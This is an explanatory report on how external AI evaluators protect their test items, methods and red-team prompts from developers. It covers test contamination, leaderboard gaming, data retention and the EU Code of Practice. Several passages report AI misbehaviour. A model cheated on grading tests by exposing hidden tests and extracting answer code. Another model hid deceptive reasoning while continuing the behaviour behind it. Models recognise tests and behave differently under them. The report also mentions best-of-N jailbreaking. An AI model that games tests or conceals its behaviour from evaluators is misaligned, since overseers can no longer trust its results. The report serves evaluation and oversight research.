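# Keeping AI red-team methods from developers while sharing them with external evaluators

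## What evaluators keep secret and who needs to know it

Companies that build advanced AI models increasingly let outside organisations test those models before release. The testers look for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as competent help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and for weak points in the safeguards meant to block that help. Many use red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the system fail or misbehave, as an adversary would. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, AI testers borrowed the term from cybersecurity, and it originated in military war games in which American "blue teams" fought enemy "red teams". A red-teamer typically writes one prompt after another, trying different strategies, until the model produces something its safeguards should have blocked.

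A red-team test becomes less useful once the developer knows the questions, the scoring or the attack techniques, because it can then prepare the model to pass. But evaluators can't keep everything secret. The developer has to provide access, answer technical questions and fix whatever the evaluators find, and other evaluators need enough detail to check the result.

The developer is the company that builds and controls the model. An external evaluator is a person or organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety practices. Two prominent evaluators are METR, a nonprofit, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. An evaluator may also want to verify another evaluator's test or reuse its methods.

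The public relies on the results but usually sees little of how testers reached them, and sometimes does not learn who the testers were. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that calls on evaluators working inside developers to disclose their methods, their findings and the terms of their access.

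### One external test, from agreement to report

In June 2026 METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The work began with a standard non-disclosure agreement. According to METR (2026), the agreement's restrictions were there to protect sensitive information that OpenAI had shared.

Evaluators do much of their work before they test the model. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a practice close to preregistration in science. Staff write down the tasks, the scoring protocols and the kind of headline claims they expect to make, and review a draft report before connecting to the model. Most of an evaluator's secrets therefore exist before the developer has supplied anything. METR, for example, had already built its Time Horizon 1.1 suite of software tasks before it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol.

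OpenAI then gave METR access through an API, a connection that carries prompts to a model and returns its answers. METR could use the final version of the model and a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails. It could also read the raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. OpenAI also provided a setup guide for outside assessors and answers to a questionnaire about risk.

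Time is often short at this stage. The AI Security Institute allows one to two weeks for even a light, automated round of tests, including checking and reporting, and several weeks for full expert red-teaming. But evaluators still tend to get only days, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) adds that testers often share one connection, which has a usage cap.

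Cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol's results hard to score. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software setup. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the tests that would grade it, and in another it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's usual rule counts every cheating attempt as a failure, and this gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the attempts as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

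OpenAI's communications and legal staff reviewed and approved the report before publication. METR understood informally that they were checking for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the exercise as robust oversight.

METR had negotiated more freedom in a pilot earlier that year with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish. METR then wrote a public report that the companies had no right to approve. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its facts.

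### The evaluator's secrets

An evaluator may have reason to protect five kinds of information during a test like this, but some people have a legitimate use for each kind.

| Information | Who needs it | Who could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Test items: single questions, prompts or tasks | Other evaluators, to repeat the test; the developer, for failures it must repair | The developer, by training on them; anyone seeking the dangerous knowledge in them |
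| Test methods: scenarios, tools, attack techniques, ways of drawing out a model's abilities | The developer, to support the test; other evaluators, to judge and reuse it | The developer, by preparing for this test alone; attackers, by copying the techniques |
| Scoring rules | Other evaluators and the public, to interpret a result | The developer, by tuning the model to the measure; a model that finds the rules during the test |
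| Timing | The developer, to arrange access and staff | The developer, by treating the test period differently; rivals and traders, by guessing a release date |
| Attacks found but not yet reported | The developer, and other developers whose models share the weakness | Anyone who wants to get past the safeguards |

The most obvious reason evaluators keep test items secret is to prevent contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data. A common defence is a held-out set, which the evaluator keeps from the developer so that nobody can train or tune the model on it. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that developers often decline to guarantee that they will not train on evaluation data. Readers may also learn something harmful from items about cyberattacks or pathogens, and a promise not to train on those items does not reduce that danger.

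Evaluators differ on how much of their methods to hide. The UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute (2024), kept the details of its methodology confidential so that nobody could use them to manipulate a test. It later wrote of giving companies enough information to trust a result and fix a problem "without revealing our full testing methodology". It also publishes Inspect, the software framework in which it writes its tests, so the secrecy covers what the tests contain and how staff use them. METR eventually publishes much of its methodology.

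Hiding a method from developers can also weaken an evaluation. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) quotes Anthropic staff on an early audit by ARC, METR's predecessor. The staff realised only after reading the final report that they could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about the approach.

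A scoring rubric can reveal more than the question it belongs to. For open-ended questions, the AI Security Institute has experts write a rubric that sets out the essential parts of a correct answer, so anyone who obtains the rubric for a question about a dangerous procedure has most of the answer. A language model grades responses against the rubric, and staff calibrate its grades using scores from human experts.

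Timing is the hardest of these to keep from a developer. Bucknall and colleagues point out that developers usually know about every test under way and control the model throughout. A developer that wanted its model to behave differently under test would therefore not need a clever way to detect one. This changes when anyone can download a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because an evaluator can then run the model on its own machines. The weights of DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models can be downloaded, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its 2025 tests of them as having no company involvement.

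Evaluators intend to tell the developer about unreported attacks, unlike the other things they keep secret, because the developer cannot strengthen a safeguard against an attack it has never seen. Until the developer fixes the safeguard, though, a working attack is as useful to a criminal as to a tester, and every extra person who knows it adds to the risk.

### The mutual privacy problem

Developers also keep secrets, namely the model's weights, architecture, training data and methods, and the details of its safeguards. Evaluators need some of this information. Bucknall and colleagues call this two-way conflict a mutual privacy problem and define it using sets.

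Let M be the developer, or "model owner" in the paper's wording, and E the evaluator. I_M is everything the developer knows or holds, and I_E is everything the evaluator knows or holds. "Information" here is broad. It includes facts, know-how, access to models and datasets, and assurances, such as evidence that the other side is keeping a promise. Each side then has two further sets:

- P_M is the part of I_M that the developer wants to keep from the evaluator, and P_E is the part of I_E that the evaluator wants to keep from the developer.
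- R_E is the part of I_M that the evaluator requires from the developer, and R_M is the part of I_E that the developer requires from the evaluator.

A privacy problem exists if the evaluator needs something that the developer wants to keep private (P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅). The paper's verbal explanation of this formula accidentally swaps the parties. A privacy problem also exists if the developer needs something that the evaluator wants to keep private (P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅). The problem is mutual when both conditions hold.

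Take a test of dangerous biology knowledge. The evaluator has written a hundred unpublished questions and a rubric, and it wants to put them to a version of the model without safeguards. A refusal from the ordinary version would not show whether the model knows the answer. The developer hesitates, because that version would help anyone who got hold of it. The developer, meanwhile, wants the session log, a record of every prompt, to confirm that the testers stay within the agreed limits. The log contains all the questions. In sets:

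- P_M = {weights, unguarded version} and R_E = {unguarded version, version number}, so P_M ∩ R_E = {unguarded version}.
- P_E = {questions, rubric, session log} and R_M = {session log, security audit}, so P_E ∩ R_M = {session log}.

Each side needs something the other wants to keep secret. The weights and the version number cause no conflict, because this evaluator does not ask for the weights and the developer is happy to give the version number. The test could proceed if the developer handed over the unguarded version, but that version would no longer be private from the evaluator, and a contract could only limit what the evaluator did with it next.

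The other conflict is easier to remove. The developer has no real use for the questions themselves. It wants assurance about the testers' conduct, and reading the log is one way to get it. If it accepted the security audit and some other proof of good conduct instead, the log would no longer be in R_M, and P_E ∩ R_M would be empty. The formalism's most useful result is probably that a party asking for information sometimes wants only assurance, and Bucknall and colleagues make a similar observation about developers' needs.

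The definition covers only two parties, so it leaves out the claims of other evaluators and the public. It also doesn't account for bargaining power. External tests are mostly voluntary, and a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can refuse to take part. Bucknall and colleagues argue that this tends to protect the developer's secrets well while giving the evaluator minimal access and no solid guarantee of its own privacy.

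### Accident, intent and inference

Secrets can leak by accident or on purpose, and a precaution against one may do nothing to prevent the other. To prevent accidental leaks, METR (2026), in an account of how it protects confidential information, warns its staff about calendar entries whose titles appear on meeting-room displays and about rooms with poor soundproofing. Reminders to be careful don't stop an insider who chooses to pass a secret on, but limiting what each person knows reduces how much they can reveal.

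Theft by outsiders is a separate risk, although an evaluator's own mistakes can make it easier. In March 2026, attackers stole a METR access key for public models. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection point that METR had exposed by mistake. In a security update that August, METR (2026) concluded that neither incident had compromised sensitive information.

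An outsider can infer a secret from clues even if nobody reveals it. METR tells staff not to confirm even that they lack access to something. If staff said "no" when they had no access to an unreleased model and declined to comment when they had it, every refusal to comment would mean "yes". Giving the same standard reply in both cases removes the clue. Bets on public prediction markets can reveal inside knowledge in the same way, so METR flags those too.

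Evaluators' secrecy precautions mostly protect developers. At METR, only the researchers directly involved know an unreleased model's capabilities, its evaluation timeline and which company built it. They refer to the model by a code name such as "playful-panda". METR shares its own methods and tasks more widely among its staff. The AI Security Institute also uses code names, one for each main AI company and another for each pre-release test.

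A developer can also infer details of a test that the evaluator hasn't disclosed. If an evaluator has just hired two virologists and asks for a week's access with the biology filters off, the developer can guess the subject of the test, and it already knows the dates.

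## How knowledge of a test changes its result

A leak changes a test's result only if a person or an automated process acts on the leaked information. A developer can do this in four main ways. It can train the model on the test items, or tune the model to score well on the evaluator's measure even without seeing the items. It can also submit many versions of a model and publish only the best result, or block the particular attacks that testers used without fixing the underlying weakness. The last three are usually deliberate, but developers often train on test items by accident because they gather more text than anyone could read.

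### Training on the test items

A language model learns by predicting text, so a model that has seen a question and its answer often enough can reproduce the answer without working it out. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured how much repetition this takes, using the 5,000 test problems of MATH, a public collection of competition mathematics. They trained small models (34 million to 344 million parameters) from scratch and mixed zero to 3,162 copies of the test into the training text. The models then wrote out full solutions, and software checked the final answers.

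With ten or fewer copies of the test, the models scored close to the uncontaminated baseline. At around 100 copies, their scores rose to the maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. These gains did not reflect mathematical ability, because when the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, every model's score fell to almost zero, as low as the scores of models that had never seen the test.

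The advantage a model gains from having seen a test in training depends on how much of its training text the test makes up. MATH's test problems come to about 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that models process, so a hundred copies made up roughly 2% of the largest model's 6.9 billion or so training tokens. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained contaminated models for longer on fresh text, the copies became a smaller share of the total and the advantage shrank. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how freely a model departs from its most likely next token, also weakened the advantage. Going from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about two for lightly contaminated ones. Scores also fell more on problems with longer solutions, probably because a model has more chances to stray from the text it has memorised.

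Training on even one copy of the test had a detectable effect. The team estimated how well a model could ever predict the test solutions after unlimited training on clean text. Almost every model trained on one copy beat that limit, although its score on the problems had barely changed.

These models are far smaller than the ones external evaluators test, so 100 copies is not a safe threshold for other models. Larger models learn more from each copy, but they also train on vastly more text, which dilutes its effect. One stray copy in a web crawl may have little effect. A developer that collected an evaluator's prompts from its own logs and used them late in training would expose the model to them in a much more concentrated form.

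Earlier research had found signs of contamination in many models. *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 31 open models on MATH and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. It compared each model's predictions of the original wording with its predictions of paraphrases, since a model that has memorised a text should do better on the original. About half the models showed evidence of leakage. Most of that evidence concerned the practice problems that both collections supply for training, which developers may legitimately use. There was less evidence that test problems had leaked. One small model, Qwen-1.8B, correctly completed every sampled passage in 223 of GSM8K's practice problems, compared with 25 of MATH's test problems.

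Outsiders still have trouble proving a leak. Xu and colleagues point out that a model trained on both the practice and the test problems can look like one that has seen neither. Their method relied partly on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) tested perplexity alone on software problems already known to have leaked, and the measure had low accuracy in identifying them.

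Developers can search their training data for test questions, but the usual filters look for matching text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, reports a search for any run of eight matching tokens and acknowledges that this misses paraphrased or translated items. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes three filters, and questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, got past all of them. In one example, the model's working required it to add 27,903 and 32,768, which makes 60,671. The model instead wrote 237, the correct answer to the question, although nothing in its working led there. Anthropic then found rephrased AIME questions and official solutions in the training data.

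A developer can't search its training data for secret test items it has never seen, and giving it the items to search for would reveal the test. An evaluator can partly solve this by putting a canary string, a distinctive run of characters, in every test document. The developer can then discard any document that contains the string without knowing the questions. This works only if whoever copies the items also copies the string, and only if the developer chooses to filter.

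### How far a partial leak moves a score

Suppose a test has 200 items and a model can really solve half of them. Forty of the items have leaked into its training data, and it answers 90% of those correctly. It gets 36 of the leaked items right and 80 of the other 160, which makes 116 out of 200, or 58%. In general:

inflation = share of items leaked × gain on each leaked item = 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.08

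The standard error of a score on 200 such items is about 3.5 percentage points, so an eight-point rise would look like a real improvement to anyone who didn't know about the leak. An evaluator that knew which 40 items had leaked could drop them and recover the true score of 50%, with a standard error of about four points. A record of who has seen which items is therefore worth keeping even after some have leaked.

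Some leaks barely change a test's result. Anthropic found 11 more problems that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved in unintended ways on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and reran those problems. The model still solved eight of them, and the company corrected the overall score from 86.81% to 86.57%.

A high score can also mislead when nothing has leaked from the evaluator. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five kinds of contamination and argues that a private test set prevents only one of them, the presence of the items themselves in training data. A secret set of medical questions may draw on published case reports that the model has already seen. A forecasting question may concern an event that happened before the model's training ended. New items may follow such a familiar pattern that the model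 can answer without the intended reasoning. The model may also find the answers during the test. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that staff at the testing company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When the staff blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, scores fell by about 15%. An evaluator that suspects a developer of training on its questions would first have to rule out these other explanations.

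### Tuning to a known measure

A developer that knows how an evaluator scores answers can train towards the score. This danger is known as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good once people treat it as a target. Bucknall and colleagues cite the law as a reason for evaluators to keep their metrics private as well as their test items.

The best measured example comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three copies of a model on different mixtures of data and compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 held-out prompts from the leaderboard, using another AI model as the judge.

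| Share of training examples from the Arena | Win rate on Arena prompts | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly. The model had become better at answering what Arena visitors ask in ways that Arena judges like. MMLU doesn't measure conversational ability, so the gain may still have been useful to users.

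This is hard to separate from training on the test items, because visitors repeat prompts. Of the Arena prompts from December 2024, 7.3% came back word for word in January 2025, so a developer with one month's prompts has some of the next month's test. Even when the individual items are withheld, a developer can benefit, for example by noticing that the test has many coding questions and adding more code to its training data.

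### Publishing the best of many versions

Singh and colleagues also found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test unreleased models privately and withhold the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those on the image leaderboard. Google tested ten. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

Testing several variants of a model and reporting only the highest score can raise its rating even if the variants are equally good. Every measured score depends partly on luck, and the highest of several tends to be a lucky one. If chance alone gives the scores of identical models a standard deviation of ten points, the best of 27 scores will be about 20 points above the true value on average.

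Singh and colleagues submitted the same model to the Arena twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other companies' models ranked between them. The scores were well within each other's margins of error, so the difference was due to chance. The team also submitted two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Nobody outside Meta and the Arena knows what the 27 variants scored, so outsiders cannot tell from the experiment how much Meta gained. Several of the researchers disclose in the paper that they work for Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard.

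A developer can do this without seeing the test items if it can get repeated scores and choose which ones the public sees. Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every score and limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time. An external evaluator could get similar protection by having the developer name the release version before testing starts, or by reporting every version it tested.

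On tests for dangerous abilities, the bias is toward low scores instead, because a developer that wants its model to look safe would publish the version with the lowest score. Anthropic's policy for Claude Opus 4.5 guards against this. The company tested several snapshots from different points in training and counted all their scores in its assessment of dangerous capabilities.

### Blocking known attacks

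A leaked test usually makes a model look more capable than it is. On some safety tests this errs on the side of caution, because a model that has memorised the answers to a virology exam will look more dangerous than it is. A leak becomes a serious problem when the developer uses it to remove the bad result without removing the danger.

Suppose a red-team test contains 200 requests for dangerous help, and a model complies with half of them. The developer obtains the whole list and trains the model to refuse, and on the next run the model complies with only 10%. If the model has only learned to recognise those particular requests, it will still comply half the time when someone words a request differently. The developer may release the model because of the 10% result.

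Some evidence suggests that safety training can be this shallow. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) studied models mostly on artificial data, with further experiments on Llama models. Safety training led the models to represent unsafe requests separately from safe ones, but they represented requests disguised by an attack more like safe ones, so they did not refuse them. Training on one more known attack might lead a model to represent that attack as unsafe without changing how it represents the next one. The study shows how such a narrow repair can happen, but it is two years old and developers have since added other safeguards, so it does not establish how often this happens.

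Penalising visible symptoms can fail in a similar way. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI penalised a model for writing deceptive reasoning. The model eventually stopped writing such reasoning but continued the behaviour it had revealed. A test that looked for deceptive reasoning would have recorded an improvement.

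The developer need not be acting in bad faith. A developer that receives a list of successful attacks has good reason to block them quickly, because doing so protects users from anyone who copies them. Repeating those attacks afterwards is misleading only if someone treats the result as a measure of general safety, so checking a repair requires attacks the developer hasn't seen.

### The Volkswagen comparison

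Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a product that performed well only under test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the company of fitting diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. The test procedure was public, so engineers knew what a car would go through in the laboratory. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned on the full emissions controls only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard.

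The EPA responded by making its tests less predictable. It told manufacturers in writing that it would add evaluations to look for such software, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015). NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015) reported that the agency would no longer rely only on laboratory testing.

Kovařík and colleagues apply the comparison to AI. In their example, a model is equally likely to be safe or misaligned (pursuing aims its developer did not intend), and a misaligned model misbehaves at random on 1% of tasks. The chance that a misaligned model gets through 1,000 tests without misbehaving is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004. A clean record would therefore cut the odds of misalignment from even to less than 1 in 20,000. But this assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use.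 If a misaligned model recognises every test and behaves well in it, it always passes, as a safe model would, so the odds stay even however many tests the evaluator runs.

An evaluator learns more from a test when neither the developer nor the model can tell it apart from ordinary use.

A model can come to behave differently under test without anyone intending it, because training keeps whatever scores well. This differs from the Volkswagen case, where someone had to write the software. Kovařík and colleagues give an example from artificial evolution. Researchers bred digital organisms and tried to weed out fast replicators by checking replication rates in particular test episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and quickly in all the others.

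Deceptive behaviour would also be harder to remove from a language model than it was from Volkswagen's cars. Volkswagen's deception was in a separable piece of software, and the fix that the EPA approved for some cars in 2017 was to replace it. A language model has no such file to replace, since its behaviour comes from the same billions of parameters as everything else it does. AI also has no simple equivalent of measuring exhaust on the road. A car's emissions are a physical quantity with a legal limit, whereas harmful behaviour in a deployed model may be rare and hard to define, and the evidence is in private conversations.

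### Evaluation awareness

Volkswagen's engineers needed to know the emissions test procedure to write software that detected it. A language model can sometimes infer from the prompt alone that it is probably being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

Training on known test scenarios could plausibly make a model more likely to recognise tests and behave differently in them. Suppose a developer learns that an evaluator tests whether a model will blackmail a manager, and the developer trains the model on similar scenes, rewarding good conduct. The model may learn not to blackmail people. It may also learn to be on its best behaviour when a scene contains a convenient secret and an obvious temptation. Both lessons earn the same reward in training, and an evaluator who uses the same kind of scene cannot tell them apart.

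Anthropic changed its training because of this possibility. Its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model had often remarked during tests that it was probably being tested, and did so more as training went on. For Claude Opus 4.5, the company removed all training scenarios that resembled the staged situations it uses to tempt models into misbehaving. An early version of the model voiced less suspicion, but the rate climbed during training and ended at about the level of Sonnet 4.5, though it might have been higher had the scenarios stayed in. Anthropic tentatively attributes the rise to having also trained the model to think about why a user might be asking something, since testing is one possible reason.

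A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort results in the same direction as a leak. *SayDo* (2026) gave hazardous tasks to models that control simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. This is a correlation, and the episodes may have differed in other ways. In one case the model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that the right answer might be to refuse, but it did the task anyway. When Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.5's internal signals of being tested, misbehaviour rose only modestly, and suppressing random signals produced part of the same effect. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness of being tested significantly more often than earlier models, again with only modest effects on behaviour.

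When a model identifies a test, there is usually a simpler explanation than that the developer has obtained the scenario. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that companies probably don't yet give to models. A model given sole charge of such a task therefore has good reason to suspect a test, even if the scenario is new. Models also raise false alarms. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B voiced suspicion of being evaluated in 9.5% of a sample of real user conversations. Some of those users may have been probing the model for weaknesses, but they were not running the researchers' tests.

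A model may recognize a test without saying so. Donnelly and colleagues cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two Claude models. When the institute asked afterwards whether an interaction had been a test, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. Yet the share of tests in which the model raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Donnelly and colleagues tried several techniques for detecting unspoken awareness from a model's internal activity, but none worked reliably.

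If a model named an unpublished test, or quoted a part of it that was not in the prompt, that would be strong evidence of a leak, but a general remark that the situation seems artificial would not be. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) treats recall of a known benchmark as a source of test awareness separate from other cues. An evaluator could also write new scenarios that look just as artificial as those that may have leaked, and compare the model's behaviour on the two sets. Better behaviour on the old scenarios would point to a leak. Similar behaviour on both would leave the question open, because a developer that knew the general method could have trained the model on scenarios of the same kind.

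## Leaks through model access and stored data

An evaluator testing a model that runs on the developer's computers has to send its prompts there. The developer's systems can't answer a prompt without reading it, so some exposure is unavoidable. The risk of a leak depends on how many copies those systems make, how long they keep them and who can open them. The evaluator also stores its prompts and the model's responses, which outsiders may try to steal.

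### The path of a test prompt

When an evaluator asks a commercial model how to grow a dangerous virus, encryption protects the question only until it reaches the service, and the company that decrypts it may not be the developer. OpenAI, for example, uses a service from the network company Cloudflare to decrypt requests sent to its US and European regional addresses.

When evaluators reach the model through a cloud company, that company may also be able to read their prompts. Microsoft runs its own abuse monitoring on the OpenAI models it hosts. This can include human review, and customers must apply to change it. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, prompts that customers send to its strongest models through Amazon's or Google's cloud stay with that cloud company.

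Once the prompt arrives, software checks it for misuse and the service usually logs it. OpenAI's abuse logs can hold prompts, responses and the verdicts of its automated classifiers, by default for up to 30 days. The virus question could therefore sit beside a label that makes it easy to find. OpenAI also stores data that particular features need in order to work:

| How the evaluator sends its material | What OpenAI stores for the feature by default | Eligible for zero data retention? |
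|---|---|---|
| Chat Completions, a basic request-and-answer interface | Usually nothing | Yes |
| Responses, a newer interface | The response, for at least 30 days | Yes |
| Batches of many prompts | Job data, until the customer deletes it | No |
| Uploaded files | The files, until the customer deletes them | No |
| Evals, OpenAI's tool for running tests | Test data, until the customer deletes it | No |

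Batches, files and Evals are the most convenient features for running a large test, but they can leave the test on OpenAI's servers indefinitely.

People may also read a prompt. Anthropic's staff cannot open retained conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled process, for example when an automated system flags possible harm. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access.

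Debugging can create further copies of test prompts. An engineer investigating a failed request might save it with the error report, and an evaluator might paste a prompt into a support ticket. In its rules on where it stores data, OpenAI classifies support requests as "system data", separate from customer content, along with structured output schemas, which are templates that specify the format of a model's answer. A schema with fields named "pathogen" and "missing step" would reveal a good deal about the test and its scoring.

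Finally, red-team prompts could end up in training data. OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, and Anthropic says it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission. These terms apply to ordinary customers, while evaluators with early access to an unreleased model negotiate their own, often without a guarantee against training. Even if training is banned, an employee who has read a flagged prompt could remember it when designing the next safeguard.

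Evaluators can unknowingly expose a test to a second developer by using that developer's hosted language model to grade the answers. The second developer then receives the question, the answer and the rubric together, which is more than the developer under test gets. Evaluators can avoid this by grading with a downloadable model run on their own machines.

### Zero data retention

The usual contractual protection is zero data retention, a developer's promise not to store the prompts and responses that pass through its service. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that, for approved customers, the company keeps no prompts or responses after processing a request and its staff cannot review them.

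Some agreements restrict logging but not other data storage. OpenAI's Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps customer content out of the abuse logs, with rare exceptions, but customers can still use features that store data. One of these, the Responses interface, keeps ordinary responses for at least 30 days unless the customer turns storage off. An evaluator that asks for "no logging" and gets this option may not realize that OpenAI can still store its data.

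Even full zero data retention has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report them. The features marked "No" in the table may still store data. The service may also hold encrypted intermediate results from a prompt on its processors for up to 24 hours to speed up repeated requests. OpenAI can give a customer written notice that it is withdrawing a model from zero data retention if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep whatever its classifiers flag and have people read it.

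Red-team prompts are especially likely to trigger that last exception, because a classifier can't easily distinguish a tester's request for help with a nerve agent from the same request by someone planning an attack. A reviewer may therefore see the most sensitive parts of a test, even if the harmless parts leave no record.

Anthropic has gone further and made retention the default for its strongest models. Since 9 June 2026 it has kept prompts and outputs from these models for 30 days, on every platform that offers them. It then deletes the data unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, in November 2026 the rule applied to Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 and four earlier models in the same families.

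Anthropic's reason for keeping the data is that some attacks only become visible across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. Red-teamers use this technique too, so a monitor built to catch it will probably catch them. Because the developer has a real safety interest in keeping the data, this is harder to settle than a dispute over training.

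An evaluator may be able to negotiate an exemption. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* allows zero data retention on these models if the company has expressly authorised it for the organisation. For a limited time, Anthropic also offers it to eligible customers for their "own internal business applications". A safety test for a public report does not obviously fit that description.

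Both companies are developing a compromise in which the customer holds the data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes storing the data in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's software scans the data for misuse and sends warnings to the customer, without Anthropic staff needing to read the data. In OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of each alert.

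Either system would keep the text of a test from the developer's staff, although the developer's software would still read it. If a known evaluator's account set off a run of severe biology alerts, OpenAI would also learn what kind of test was under way.

### Why evaluators can rarely check

An evaluator cannot tell from the model's answer whether the developer has deleted or kept a prompt, because the answer is the same in both cases. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* reports that evaluators are often limited to black-box access, where they can query the model and read its outputs but not look inside it. Even deeper access to the model would not show them the developer's logs and backups.

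An outside audit can establish whether a company follows its deletion procedure, but it can't easily rule out a copy that nobody told the auditors about. Anthropic's access log helps somewhat, and eligible organisations can add their own audit logs and self-managed encryption keys. Withdrawing a key can make a stored copy unreadable, but it doesn't affect a copy that someone made earlier, while the system was processing the prompt as unencrypted text.

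An evaluator could also invent a fact, send it in a prompt to only one developer and later ask that developer's new models about it. If a model reproduced the fact, that would be strong evidence that the developer had kept the prompt and trained on it. Failure to reproduce it would prove little, because the experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that a developer could train a model on a single prompt without the model being able to repeat it. The test would also miss a developer that only read the prompts. Secure enclaves, which are hardware-protected environments whose memory the machine's operator cannot read, are an attempt to replace trust in the developer with technical proof.

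### The EU Code of Practice

In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts had drafted to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Appendix 3.5 of its safety and security chapter, companies that sign the Code agree not to undermine external evaluations by "storing and/or analysing inputs and/or outputs from test runs" unless the evaluators have expressly permitted it.

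This is broader than zero data retention because it covers analysis as well as storage. A misuse classifier that reads each prompt and immediately discards it stores nothing, but on a plain reading it still analyses the input. Anthropic's and OpenAI's new monitoring systems would also seem to need the evaluator's permission, wherever the data is stored, because the sentence contains no exception for abuse monitoring.

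Under this wording, a developer could make permission a condition of access, and an evaluator with no other way to test the model might agree. The provision also gives evaluators no way to check whether the developer complies. By contrast, the same appendix requires evaluators to have suitable information security and, if they need the developer's confidential information, to agree to protect it.

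The Code is also voluntary, so the undertaking binds only developers that sign. CSET explains that signing brings a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code is complying with the Act. This gives developers a strong reason to sign. Signatories can still skip external evaluation when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or when they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

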